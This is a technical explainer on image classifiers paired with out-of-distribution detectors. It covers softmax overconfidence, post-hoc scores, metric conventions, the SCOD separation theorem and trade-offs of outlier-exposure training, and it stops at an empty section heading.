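# Image classifiers paired with a separate out-of-distribution detector

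## What the two modules are and what passes between them

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a list that is fixed once training ends. It learns the classes from labelled examples. A classifier trained on cats, dogs and trucks therefore gives a picture of an aeroplane one of those three labels. Pictures that come from the same source as the training data and show one of the listed classes are in-distribution (ID). Other pictures, such as the aeroplane, are out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD detector is a second module that determines whether to accept the classifier's label, usually using data from the classifier. A detector is post-hoc if the builder adds it to a trained classifier without changing the classifier's weights.

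### Why the aeroplane gets a label

The last layer of the network outputs one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\exp(z_1) + \dots + \exp(z_K)}$$

Suppose the aeroplane yields logits of 1.0 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 4.0 for truck. The probabilities are then 4.6%, 2.8% and 92.6%. They sum to one whatever the picture shows, with no share left for "none of these". Subtracting ten from all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. A picture with weak evidence for every class can therefore get as high a top probability as a picture with strong evidence for one.

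Classifiers seldom give nearly even probabilities for unknown pictures. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explained that the exponential in the softmax grows fast, so a small lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received 91% on average. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point to a cause earlier in the network, in the features it learns. A network trained on cats and dogs learns features that distinguish the two, and an aeroplane may happen to have some of those features, although it looks like neither animal.

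### One picture, step by step

The feature extractor, which is the first and much larger part of the network, turns the pixels of the aeroplane picture $x$ into a vector of features, $e(x)$. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector $b$, which holds a constant for each class, to give the logits $z = W e(x) + b$. A plain classifier stops once it has labelled the picture with the class that has the largest logit, here "truck".

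In the two-module pipeline, the network also passes information to the detector, and designs differ most in what information that is. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 differently trained copies of one network architecture. Seven of the detectors mainly use the network's outputs (logits or probabilities), four use its features, and seven combine the two. Two also use activations from earlier layers, and one uses gradients, which measure how strongly a quantity responds to small changes in the network.

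From these data the detector computes a single number, the detection score $s(x)$, where higher means more like the training data. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's probability for its top class, which is 0.926 for the aeroplane. The pipeline compares the score with a threshold $\tau$ and returns either the label or a rejection, which Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, write as $\emptyset$:

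$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{label}(x) & \text{if } s(x) \ge \tau \\ \emptyset & \text{if } s(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.95 the pipeline rejects the aeroplane. With 0.90 it returns "truck".

The detector can withhold a label but cannot replace it with another. Some detectors alter the picture or the activations before computing the score, so the builder has to keep the unaltered computation for the label separate from the altered one for the score. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) shows that mixing them can reduce accuracy. Its score measures the angle between a picture's features and the mean features of the nearest class. Using the same measure to choose the label as well reduced one network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, from 75.08% to 71.66%.

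### The order of fitting

The builder first trains the classifier on labelled ID pictures and freezes its weights, then computes any statistics the detector needs. Nguyen and colleagues pass ID pictures through the frozen network and store the mean feature vector of each class. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) uses a small labelled calibration set to compute and store class prototypes, or typical activation patterns, at several hidden layers. MSP doesn't need any stored statistics.

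The builder sets the threshold last, and held-out ID pictures are the natural choice for setting it. Builders commonly choose a threshold that accepts 95% of these pictures. With 1,000 of them, the builder sorts the scores from low to high and uses the 51st as the threshold, so that 950 pictures pass.

Each step depends on the one before. If someone retrains the classifier, its features change, so the stored class means no longer match them and the old threshold no longer fits the scale of the scores. Calibration also depends on the ID pictures used. *TriScore* (2026) calibrates its method using only one set of ID validation pictures, and its first assumption is that this set represents the ID pictures encountered in actual use.

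Many detectors also have settings to tune, so the claim that a detector "needs no OOD data" deserves some suspicion. Krumpl and colleagues define the post-hoc task as one without OOD samples in calibration, yet they tuned the detectors' settings on a validation set that held both ID and OOD pictures. That is a reasonable way to compare detectors fairly, but a builder who has no OOD pictures cannot tune a detector this way.

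### Three degrees of separation

How separate the second module really is varies a good deal.

The simplest detector is a formula applied to the classifier's output. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), for example, returns the largest entry in the softmax output. The classifier is the only network, and the builder only has to set the threshold.

A detector is more separate from the classifier when it has its own parameters, fitted on the classifier's features. These parameters can be as simple as stored class means. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) distinguishes detectors with a predefined rule from learning-based detectors, which infer their rule from the network's responses. A learning-based detector can itself be a small network. Hendrycks and Gimpel built an early one, which they called an abnormality module. They trained a digit classifier with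 an attached decoder that reconstructs the input picture, froze these layers, and then trained further layers to tell clean training pictures from blurred, rotated or noisy copies. The module separated digits almost perfectly from five sorts of foreign picture, including typeface letters, on which maximum softmax probability (MSP) had done worst. Such a detector still depends on the classifier's layers, so it cannot use information they discard.

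The two modules are most separate when the detector has its own network. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a detector that could be used this way. It takes frozen features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, and measures how far a new picture lies from the ID pictures in that feature space. It is fitted without class labels, and it matched or slightly outperformed the paper's more complex detector at all three network sizes. A builder can replace the classifier without refitting this kind of detector, as long as the classes stay the same.

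In their survey, Hendrickx and colleagues call a rejector "dependent" if it uses the predictor's output or properties and "separated" if it shares nothing with the predictor. MSP and detectors that use the classifier's features are both dependent. A separated rejector can run first, as a filter, so that the classifier doesn't have to process the rejected pictures. In their "integrated" architecture, a single model learns both to classify and to reject, so there is no second module.

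### Kinds of unknown picture

A semantic shift introduces new classes. If a classifier trained on cats, dogs and trucks receives an image of an aeroplane, none of its labels can be correct. A covariate shift changes how known classes look. A dog in fog, or one photographed with a different camera, is still a dog, and the classifier may well recognise it.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject the foggy dog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for OOD detectors, counts such pictures as ID because their true class is on the list. Other work counts them as OOD, which requires a cutoff for how much a picture can change before it stops being ID. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show how arbitrary that cutoff is. They gradually brightened test pictures from CIFAR-10, the ten-class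 counterpart of CIFAR-100, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%, with no clear point where the pictures stopped being ID. From here on, "OOD" means a new class unless stated otherwise.

Near-OOD pictures closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD pictures barely resemble it. For the cat, dog and truck classifier, a fox is near and a page of handwriting is far. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put other collections of everyday objects in the near group, and digits, textures and scenery in the far group. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover too much for similarity of meaning to give a clear boundary, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" in an ImageNet result from their benchmark therefore means "hard for earlier detectors", so lower near-OOD scores are expected.

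### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, one of the two most commonly reported metrics, is the probability that a random ID picture gets a higher detection score than a random OOD picture, with ties counted as half. For example, if four ID pictures score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and two OOD pictures of aeroplanes score 0.7 and 0.3, the ID picture scores higher in six of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but a system in use does need a threshold, so AUROC is a rather indirect measure of how well it works.

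*In or Out?* (2023) defines FPR95 as the false positive rate, or the share of OOD pictures the detector accepts, when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID pictures. A lower FPR95 is better. If a test has 1,000 ID pictures and 200 OOD pictures of aeroplanes, and the threshold that accepts 950 ID pictures also accepts 60 of the aeroplanes, FPR95 is 30%.

This definition treats ID as the positive class, but many papers treat OOD as positive. FPR95 is then the share of ID pictures that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD pictures. In the same test, catching 190 of the 200 aeroplanes takes a stricter threshold, which might reject 400 of the 1,000 ID pictures and give the same detector an FPR95 of 40%. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) documents the mismatch and cites two published works whose FPR95 figures are different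 metrics. AUROC does not have this problem, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

The choice of positive class can differ even between versions of the same benchmark. The first *OpenOOD* (2022) took ID as positive, whereas Zhang and colleagues define OOD as positive for version 1.5. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) reports FPR95 with ID as positive and cites OpenOOD for that choice. The direction of the score also varies. In *TriScore*, a larger score means more evidence that the picture is OOD. A reader has to check both conventions before comparing two results.

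### From Chow's reject option to ODIN

Classifiers that can reject an input are older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, described a machine for reading printed characters with one channel per character and another for rejection. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, analysed how errors fall as rejections rise. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate the optimal rule, which is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely class, given the observation, is below a threshold set by the relative losses for errors and rejections. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $d$, then accepting a picture whose most likely class has probability $w$ has an average loss of $1 - w$. Rejection therefore has the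 lower loss when $w < 1 - d$. If the loss for a rejection is a tenth of the loss for an error, the threshold is 0.9.

The rule assumes that the probabilities are correct and that the image belongs to one of the classes. It suits a smudged picture that could be a cat or a dog, and Hendrickx and colleagues call rejecting such a picture ambiguity rejection. Rejecting the aeroplane is what they call novelty rejection, and Chow's argument gives no guarantee for it. MSP detection also compares the largest probability with a threshold, but it does so to detect images that belong to none of the classes, which the rule assumes do not occur.

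*Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) describes a working two-module system at the US standards institute NIST, in which a reject module followed a recognition module. Some of its inputs were OOD in today's sense, because the software that cut handwriting into single characters sometimes left two digits joined. The classifier labelled a merged 5 and 6 as a 7. A plain threshold on the top output raised accuracy on the accepted characters from 94% to 98% but rejected 15% of characters. A second neural network, which took all ten outputs, did no better than the threshold, even though its training examples came from the same 2,100 forms as the test examples. Garris and Wilson found that the nine losing outputs carried almost no further information about whether the label was right, and concluded that an effective rejection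 network needs information from before the classifier's final processing. Fourteen of the 21 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested use such information.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". They tested maximum softmax probability (MSP) on finding both the classifier's own errors and out-of-distribution pictures, and reached AUROCs of 0.93 on the errors of a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.95 on photographs of scenes. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), Liang, Li and Srikant introduced ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the picture before taking the softmax score. They specified that once the detector accepts a picture, the original, unaltered version goes through the network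 for its label, so the predictions on in-distribution pictures don't change.

ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against cropped pictures from another collection. Liang and colleagues had tuned its settings on 1,000 pictures from the same OOD dataset, whereas Zhang and colleagues later used separate validation classes. Detectors have since done much worse on harder tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a benchmark with OOD pictures from ImageNet's own validation set. The lowest FPR95 on it was 64.4%, across 21 post-hoc detectors and all the networks tested. The network that did best on the other OOD datasets averaged 21.2% on them but 65.0% on this benchmark.

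## Deciding whether detection should be separate from classification

A post-hoc detector can use only what the classifier has already learned. A builder can instead change the training so that one network learns both to classify and to recognise unknown pictures. Most of these methods need outliers, which are pictures of other things, collected beforehand to stand in for the unknown pictures the system will receive in use. Whether to train this way depends on how much it improves detection and how it affects the classifier, and the evidence on both is mixed.

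### Training one network for both tasks

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class $y$ for a picture $x$. The loss is small when this probability is high.

The most direct change is to add a class for outliers. The network gets $K+1$ outputs instead of $K$, every outlier is labeled $K+1$, and the loss stays the same. The cat, dog and truck classifier would have a fourth output for "other", trained on images of chairs, waterfalls and so on. The detection score is either $1 - p_{K+1}(x)$ or the largest probability among the known classes.

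Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, keeps the $K$ outputs and trains the network to be unsure about outliers. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, whose own method builds on it, give the loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(\tilde{x})\right]$$

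where $\tilde{x}$ is an outlier and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when all classes get equal probability. The aeroplane from the previous section, with probabilities of 4.6%, 2.8% and 92.6%, has an outlier term of 2.24, and equal thirds would bring it down to 1.10. After training, MSP serves as the detection score.

Energy fine-tuning is a variant that uses the energy, $E(x) = -\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$, which is low when at least one logit is high. The loss penalises in-distribution images whose energy is above one margin and outliers whose energy is below another.

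A confidence branch is an extra output that uses the network's features to estimate how confident the network should be. *OpenOOD* groups it with methods that change training without adding outliers. The branch trains along with the classifier, so it is not post-hoc.

The remaining option is to train a binary discriminator, which tells ID pictures from outliers, jointly with the classifier. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave a network $K+1$ outputs but kept the last one out of the softmax. That output gives $d(x)$, the estimated probability that the picture is ID. The loss is

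$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log d(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\log(1 - d(\tilde{x}))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right]$$

The detection terms and the classification term act on different outputs, so the two tasks affect each other only through the weights they share. The discriminator can also learn from unlabeled ID images, which outlier exposure and the extra-class method cannot use directly. When only 10% of the ID training images had labels, joint training did better than outlier exposure.

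These designs have more in common than their losses suggest. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each would learn with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Let $d(x)$ now be the true probability that a training picture $x$ is ID, and $q_k(x)$ the probability of class $k$ if it is. Under outlier exposure with a matching weight, the target for $x$ is the class probabilities $q_k(x)$ a fraction $d(x)$ of the time, and equal probabilities otherwise. Cross-entropy is smallest when the output equals this blend:

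$$p_k(x) = d(x)\, q_k(x) + \frac{1 - d(x)}{K}$$

If the aeroplane has $d = 0.1$ and $q_{\text{truck}} = 0.926$, its top probability is 0.39 instead of 0.93. With an extra class, the probability of a known class is $d(x)\,q_k(x)$, and $1 - p_{K+1}(x)$ equals $d(x)$. So outlier exposure, the extra class and the joint discriminator all estimate $d(x)$ and $q_k(x)$ but combine them differently. All three estimate $d(x)$ using the outliers in the training set, which may not resemble the unknown pictures that arrive later.

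### Why the best classifier can ignore unknown pictures

*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) gives the main theoretical argument for separation. It covers selective classification with out-of-distribution data (SCOD), where the system should reject both unknown pictures and in-distribution pictures that it would probably label wrongly.

ID pictures and their labels follow a distribution $p_I(x, y)$, and OOD pictures follow $p_O(x)$. A classifier $h$ gives every picture a label $h(x)$. A selector $c$ accepts each picture with probability $c(x)$, which is simply 0 or 1 if the selector is an ordinary threshold. Three quantities describe how well the pair works:

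$$\text{tpr}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{p_I}[c(x)], \qquad \text{fpr}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{p_O}[c(x)], \qquad R_S(h,c) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_I}[\ell(y, h(x))\, c(x)]}{\text{tpr}(c)}$$

Here $\text{tpr}$ is the share of ID pictures that the selector accepts and $\text{fpr}$ is the share of OOD pictures that it accepts. $R_S$ is the average loss on accepted ID pictures, where $\ell(y, h(x))$ is the loss for giving the label $h(x)$ to a picture of class $y$. The builder chooses a minimum acceptance rate for ID pictures and a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then looks for the $h$ and $c$ that solve

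$$\min_{h,\,c}\; (1-\alpha)\, R_S(h,c) + \alpha\, \text{fpr}(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{tpr}(c) \ge \text{tpr}_{\min}$$

The Bayes classifier $h_B$ gives each picture the label with the lowest expected loss under $p_I(y \mid x)$, which is the most probable class if all wrong labels are equally bad. By Theorem 1, if a pair $(h^*, c^*)$ solves the problem, then $(h_B, c^*)$ solves it too. The best classifier for ID data alone therefore stays optimal when OOD data are mixed in, regardless of what the OOD pictures show or how many there are.

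The proof is short. Take any selector $c$ and hold it fixed. Both acceptance rates depend on $c$ but not on $h$, so a change of classifier cannot alter them. OOD pictures enter the objective only through $\text{fpr}(c)$: any label for an aeroplane is wrong, so the objective charges for accepting the picture and not for the choice of label. That leaves the risk on accepted ID pictures:

$$R_S(h,c) = \frac{1}{\text{tpr}(c)} \int p_I(x)\, c(x) \left[\sum_y p_I(y \mid x)\, \ell(y, h(x))\right] dx$$

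The bracket is the expected loss on one picture. The factor in front of it is never negative and does not depend on $h$, so the integral is smallest when $h$ minimises the bracket for each picture, which the Bayes classifier does by definition. Hence $R_S(h_B, c) \le R_S(h, c)$ for every $h$ and every $c$, including $h^*$ and $c^*$. Replacing $h^*$ with $h_B$ therefore cannot raise the objective, and it leaves the constraint unchanged.

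Suppose a foggy picture shows a dog with probability 0.6, a cat with probability 0.3 and a truck with probability 0.1. The label "dog" has an expected loss of 0.4 and "cat" has 0.7. If a selector accepts the picture half the time, the two labels contribute 0.2 and 0.35 to the expected loss, and "dog" is still the better label.

### What the theorem does not settle

The best classifier can be chosen without considering the selector, but the best selector depends on the classifier because it combines the risk of a wrong label with the evidence that the picture is OOD. Theorem 1 therefore supports training the classifier as if OOD pictures did not exist, but not designing the detector without regard to the classifier.

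The theorem also compares ideal functions, not trained networks. The Bayes classifier is the best possible one on every picture at once, but a real network has limited capacity and data, so reducing its errors on some pictures may increase them on others. In that case the selector does matter for training. Since $R_S$ counts only accepted pictures, a small network might do better if its training focuses on those, even at the expense of accuracy on the rejected ones.

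The theorem also does not cover the features a network learns. Training on outliers might improve the features for both tasks or spoil the ones that classification needs, and the proof is compatible with either result. Sharing features also has the drawback that the detector will miss any differences between inputs that the classifier's features do not capture.

Franc and colleagues also prove that no learning algorithm that sees only ID data can guarantee to come close to the best pair for every possible OOD distribution, however much ID data it gets. The only exception is the trivial case with a single selector to choose from. Intuitively, two OOD distributions can require different selectors even when the ID training data are identical. A detector fitted without OOD examples therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not, about what unknown pictures look like. Training with outliers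 replaces this with the assumption that the outliers are representative.

### The practical reasons for a separate detector

Post-hoc detection is appealing largely for practical reasons. A builder can add the detector to a classifier that someone else trained, perhaps at great expense. The labels and ID accuracy stay the same, as long as any edited activations aren't used to compute the label. The builder doesn't have to guess what the unknown pictures will be and collect examples of them, and can later switch to a better detector without changing the classifier. *OpenOOD* adds that such detectors work with many network architectures and training losses.

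Retraining can also go wrong in ways that benchmark results rarely show. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a classifier of apple-leaf diseases with several of these methods. With a high learning rate and a large weight on the outliers, outlier exposure pushed the classifier towards equal class probabilities on the leaves as well as on the outliers. Another method, WOODS, learns from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD pictures. In early runs, its penalty on the mixture grew until it dominated training, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to cap the penalty to stabilise training.

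A separate detector can still learn from OOD data. Franc and colleagues propose POSCOD, which trains the classifier on ID data in the usual way, then trains a second module to tell ID pictures from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD pictures. The mixture could be a recording of what the system receives in use. On ImageNet, the second module is one layer on top of the classifier's features. Combined with MSP, it outperformed all the post-hoc scores they tried on all five OOD test sets. However, the training mixture included other pictures from those same sets, which is realistic for a system that records its own inputs but not for one that receives new kinds of OOD pictures.

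### What outlier training does to accuracy

If the two tasks conflict, training for detection should make the classifier worse. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe three ways this can happen.

- **Contradictory gradients.** Outlier exposure lowers each logit whose class has a probability above $1/K$ and raises the others. For the aeroplane it lowers "truck" but raises "cat" and "dog", although the picture shows neither.
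- **False likelihood.** A logit measures how far the features lie beyond a boundary, not how close they are to typical members of the class. An outlier far beyond all the trucks can have a higher "truck" logit than a real truck.
- **Distribution shift.** Outlier exposure drags the features of outliers towards the middle of the feature space, where they can mix with ID features.

Their alternative, in-distribution compatible outlier exposure (ICE), replaces the last linear layer. The new layer scores each class by the distance from the features $e$ to a learned class centre $m_k$:

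$$h_k(e) = -(e - m_k)^\top (LL^\top)^{-1} (e - m_k)$$

The network also learns the matrix $L$, which sets the weight of each direction in feature space. The loss adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy. The term $-h_y(e)$ pulls ID features towards their own class centre, and the term $-\log(1 - \exp(\max_k h_k(\tilde{e})))$ pushes each outlier away from its nearest centre.

On CIFAR-10, a plainly trained network reached 95.11% accuracy, while networks trained from scratch with outlier exposure, the energy loss and ICE reached 94.88%, 94.13% and 96.38%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, the plain network reached 76.01%, and the other three reached 75.82%, 75.75% and 77.74%. Training for detection therefore lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and with ICE accuracy rose. When Wu, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a finished classifier on CIFAR-10 instead, all three methods ended slightly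 above 95.11%. Detection also improved, with the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 falling from 56.0% with MSP to about 4%.

ICE is not better in every respect, as outlier exposure had a lower FPR95 on CIFAR-100 (31.8% against 35.0%). ICE also depends heavily on the balance of its terms, and without the term that pulls ID features together, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 90.44%. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of the CIFAR images, and few builders will have outliers that match their own data so well.

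The loss in accuracy can be much larger than clean test pictures show. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, also measured accuracy on in-distribution pictures with added random noise, which is a covariate shift. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the outliers were small ImageNet pictures, and for a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, they came from the other 800.

| Classifier and method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
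|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, MSP | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, energy score | 96.1% | 87.4% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |
| ImageNet-200, ordinary training, MSP | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-200, ordinary training, energy score | 85.2% | 74.8% | 51.9% |
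| ImageNet-200, outlier exposure | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-200, energy fine-tuning | 84.1% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet-200, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning | 85.7% | 75.6% | 49.1% |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure left clean accuracy almost unchanged but lowered accuracy on noisy pictures by about 15 percentage points. A network can represent a noisy picture of a dog and a picture of an unknown object similarly, so training it to be less confident about unknown objects also makes it less confident about noisy pictures of dogs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error for shifted ID pictures that rises as the outlier loss falls. The bound is nontrivial only if the shifted ID pictures and the OOD pictures are similar enough.

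The weight given to the outlier term strongly affects both detection and classification error on noisy images. In a separate experiment with energy fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a very small weight reduced FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7% and left the error on noisy images at about 9.5%. The largest weight reduced FPR95 to 6.1% but raised the error to 24.4%.

As a remedy, Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, which fine-tunes a finished classifier to flag unknown pictures without becoming less confident in its labels. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its mean gives the probabilities for the label, and its spread indicates whether the picture is OOD. On outliers, the loss increases the spread and penalises any change in the mean from its value before fine-tuning. This in effect separates detection from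 classification inside one network, and it preserved accuracy on noisy pictures in both halves of the table.

A similar conflict arises in test-time adaptation, which updates a classifier on unlabelled pictures as they arrive, for example after a change in the weather. Some methods make the classifier more confident on pictures that seem to be ID and less confident on those that seem to be OOD. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, trace the conflict to mistakes in this sorting. Even with the best threshold for the scores they tested, they could sort only about 76% of pictures correctly when the ID data were corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, and about 61% with Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset. Many ID pictures therefore receive the update meant for OOD ones.

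The ROSETTA method gives the two tasks different targets. It turns the features of apparent ID pictures towards the typical direction for their class and shrinks the feature vectors of apparent OOD pictures. Added to a standard adaptation method called TENT, it raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures from 79.4% to 84.3% and AUROC from 0.654 to 0.938. Some of the trade-off remains. Without the shrinking term, accuracy was higher, at 85.7%, but AUROC was lower, at 0.856. Across two adaptation methods and two datasets, adding that term lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points. A frozen classifier avoids this conflict but misses the benefit of adapting. Without adaptation, accuracy was 81.7%.

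### The case for joint training

Despite these drawbacks, there is evidence that the two tasks can help each other. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using photographs from OpenImages as outliers, and tested them on several other kinds of OOD images. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 53.0% for a plain classifier with MSP, 15.2% for outlier exposure and 16.0% for a joint network that combined its discriminator with its class probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 67.6%, 35.0% and 33.0%. The joint network was also slightly more accurate than the plain one, at 95.28% against 95.16% on CIFAR-10 and 77.35% against 77.16% on CIFAR-100.

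Sharing a network was part of the reason. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the discriminator as a separate network, without class labels, and combined it with the plain classifier, the average FPR95 was 21.4% on CIFAR-10 and 41.9% on CIFAR-100.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried pairing the plain classifier with the discriminator from the joint network. The pair averaged 16.0% and 33.4%, almost the same as the joint network by itself. So the discriminator benefits from learning the classes, but the classifier in use does not have to come from the same network. A builder could keep a finished classifier and add a jointly trained network only as a detector, but would then have to run two networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat this result as a curiosity and prefer the joint network because its classifier is more accurate, but the difference is less than 0.2 percentage points.

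There is reason to think that one network has room for both tasks. Wu, Yu and colleagues start from neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to give all pictures of a class nearly the same features, aligned with that class's weights in the last layer. ID features then occupy about as many dimensions as there are classes, which is usually far fewer than the feature vector has. Their separation loss moves outliers into the unused dimensions by minimising

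$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left|\hat{e}^\top \hat{w}_k\right|$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the outlier's feature vector and $\hat{w}_k$ the weights of class $k$, both scaled to length one. On CIFAR-100 this gave an average FPR95 of 29.6%, about 8 percentage points lower than outlier exposure.

The averages overstate the benefit of outlier training, though, because easy test sets contribute most of the improvement. For Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, joint training reduced FPR95 on photographs of house numbers from 47.9% to 8.6%, but on CIFAR-100 pictures, which are near-OOD, only from 60.4% to 58.8%. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, joint training raised FPR95 from 80.6% to 82.7%, and outlier exposure raised it to 84.6%. Training on outliers that are mostly unlike the ID classes seems to do little to help a network detect OOD pictures that resemble those classes.

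### Trained and post-hoc detectors compared

*OpenOOD*, which compared methods from several related fields in 2022, found that post-hoc detectors were generally no worse than methods that need training, and found no clear need for extra data. The choice of data explains much of the difference between these findings and the large gains on CIFAR. In the table above, outlier training reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by a factor of five or more. On ImageNet-200, where the tests included OOD sets designed to be hard, using the energy score from an unmodified classifier worked better than outlier exposure or energy fine-tuning. Only Decoupled Uncertainty Learning did better, by less than three percentage points.

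In Shah's newer comparison, training with outliers worked better than post-hoc scoring. The classifier sorted photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy". The outliers were 1,600 varied pictures from ImageNet-O, and the OOD test sets contained cars, textures and flowers. On flowers, the most similar to leaves, MSP had an AUROC of 0.415 and the post-hoc energy score 0.404, both worse than chance. Outlier exposure reached 0.826, energy fine-tuning 0.952 and the extra class 0.999. Accuracy, averaged over the five classes, was 93.4% with ordinary training and ranged from 91.6% to 94.4% with the other methods, with the extra class highest.

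Shah regards the extra class as an upper bound because it needs labelled OOD examples, but outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 outliers, so the extra class had no additional information. The narrow task may better explain its near-perfect results. If every ID picture shows an apple leaf, a network can probably learn to recognize "anything else" from a modest number of examples. That would be much harder for a classifier with a thousand varied classes.

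The comparison also puts post-hoc detection at a disadvantage, because its main results include only scores computed from the outputs. When Shah measured the distance from a picture's features to those of the nearest training pictures, the unmodified classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers. The same passage gives 0.58 for MSP, which conflicts with the 0.415 in the main results, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but much of the gap came from the choice of score. Fine-tuning still helped, raising the AUROC for the same feature distance to 0.98.

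Retraining does not always require outliers. Shah replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so that all five outputs could be low at once. This raised the AUROC on flowers to 0.794 and accuracy to 94.2%.

### Which design suits which case

A post-hoc detector is the sensible starting point when the classifier already exists, when it must handle noise or bad weather, or when nobody can predict what the unknown images will show. The builder should try scores based on features as well as outputs before concluding that the classifier needs retraining.

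Outlier training is more attractive when the ID classes are narrow and the likely OOD pictures are easy to collect. For example, users of a leaf-disease app will photograph flowers, fingers and garden furniture, and pictures of these are plentiful. Fine-tuning with a small weight on the outliers is safer than training from scratch with a large one, and the builder should check accuracy on degraded ID pictures as well as clean ones. If the main danger is near-OOD pictures, such as foxes sent to a classifier of cats and dogs, a general collection of outliers will probably help little, and it is better to look for examples close to the known classes.

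If outliers are available but the classifier must not change, the builder can train a second module on the classifier's features, as in POSCOD, or run a jointly trained network alongside the classifier, which requires more computation for every picture. Joint training in a single network makes most sense for a new system, particularly one that has many unlabelled ID pictures and can't accommodate two networks. If the classifier will keep adapting in use, detection has to adapt with it.

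## Choosing and training the classifier

A post-hoc detector depends on the classifier's logits and features, so the choice of classifier partly determines how well detection can work. Recent experiments show that the most accurate classifier often does not give the detector the best data, though many researchers have assumed that it does. If it did, builders could choose a classifier by its accuracy, which they can measure without any OOD images.

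### The case for accuracy

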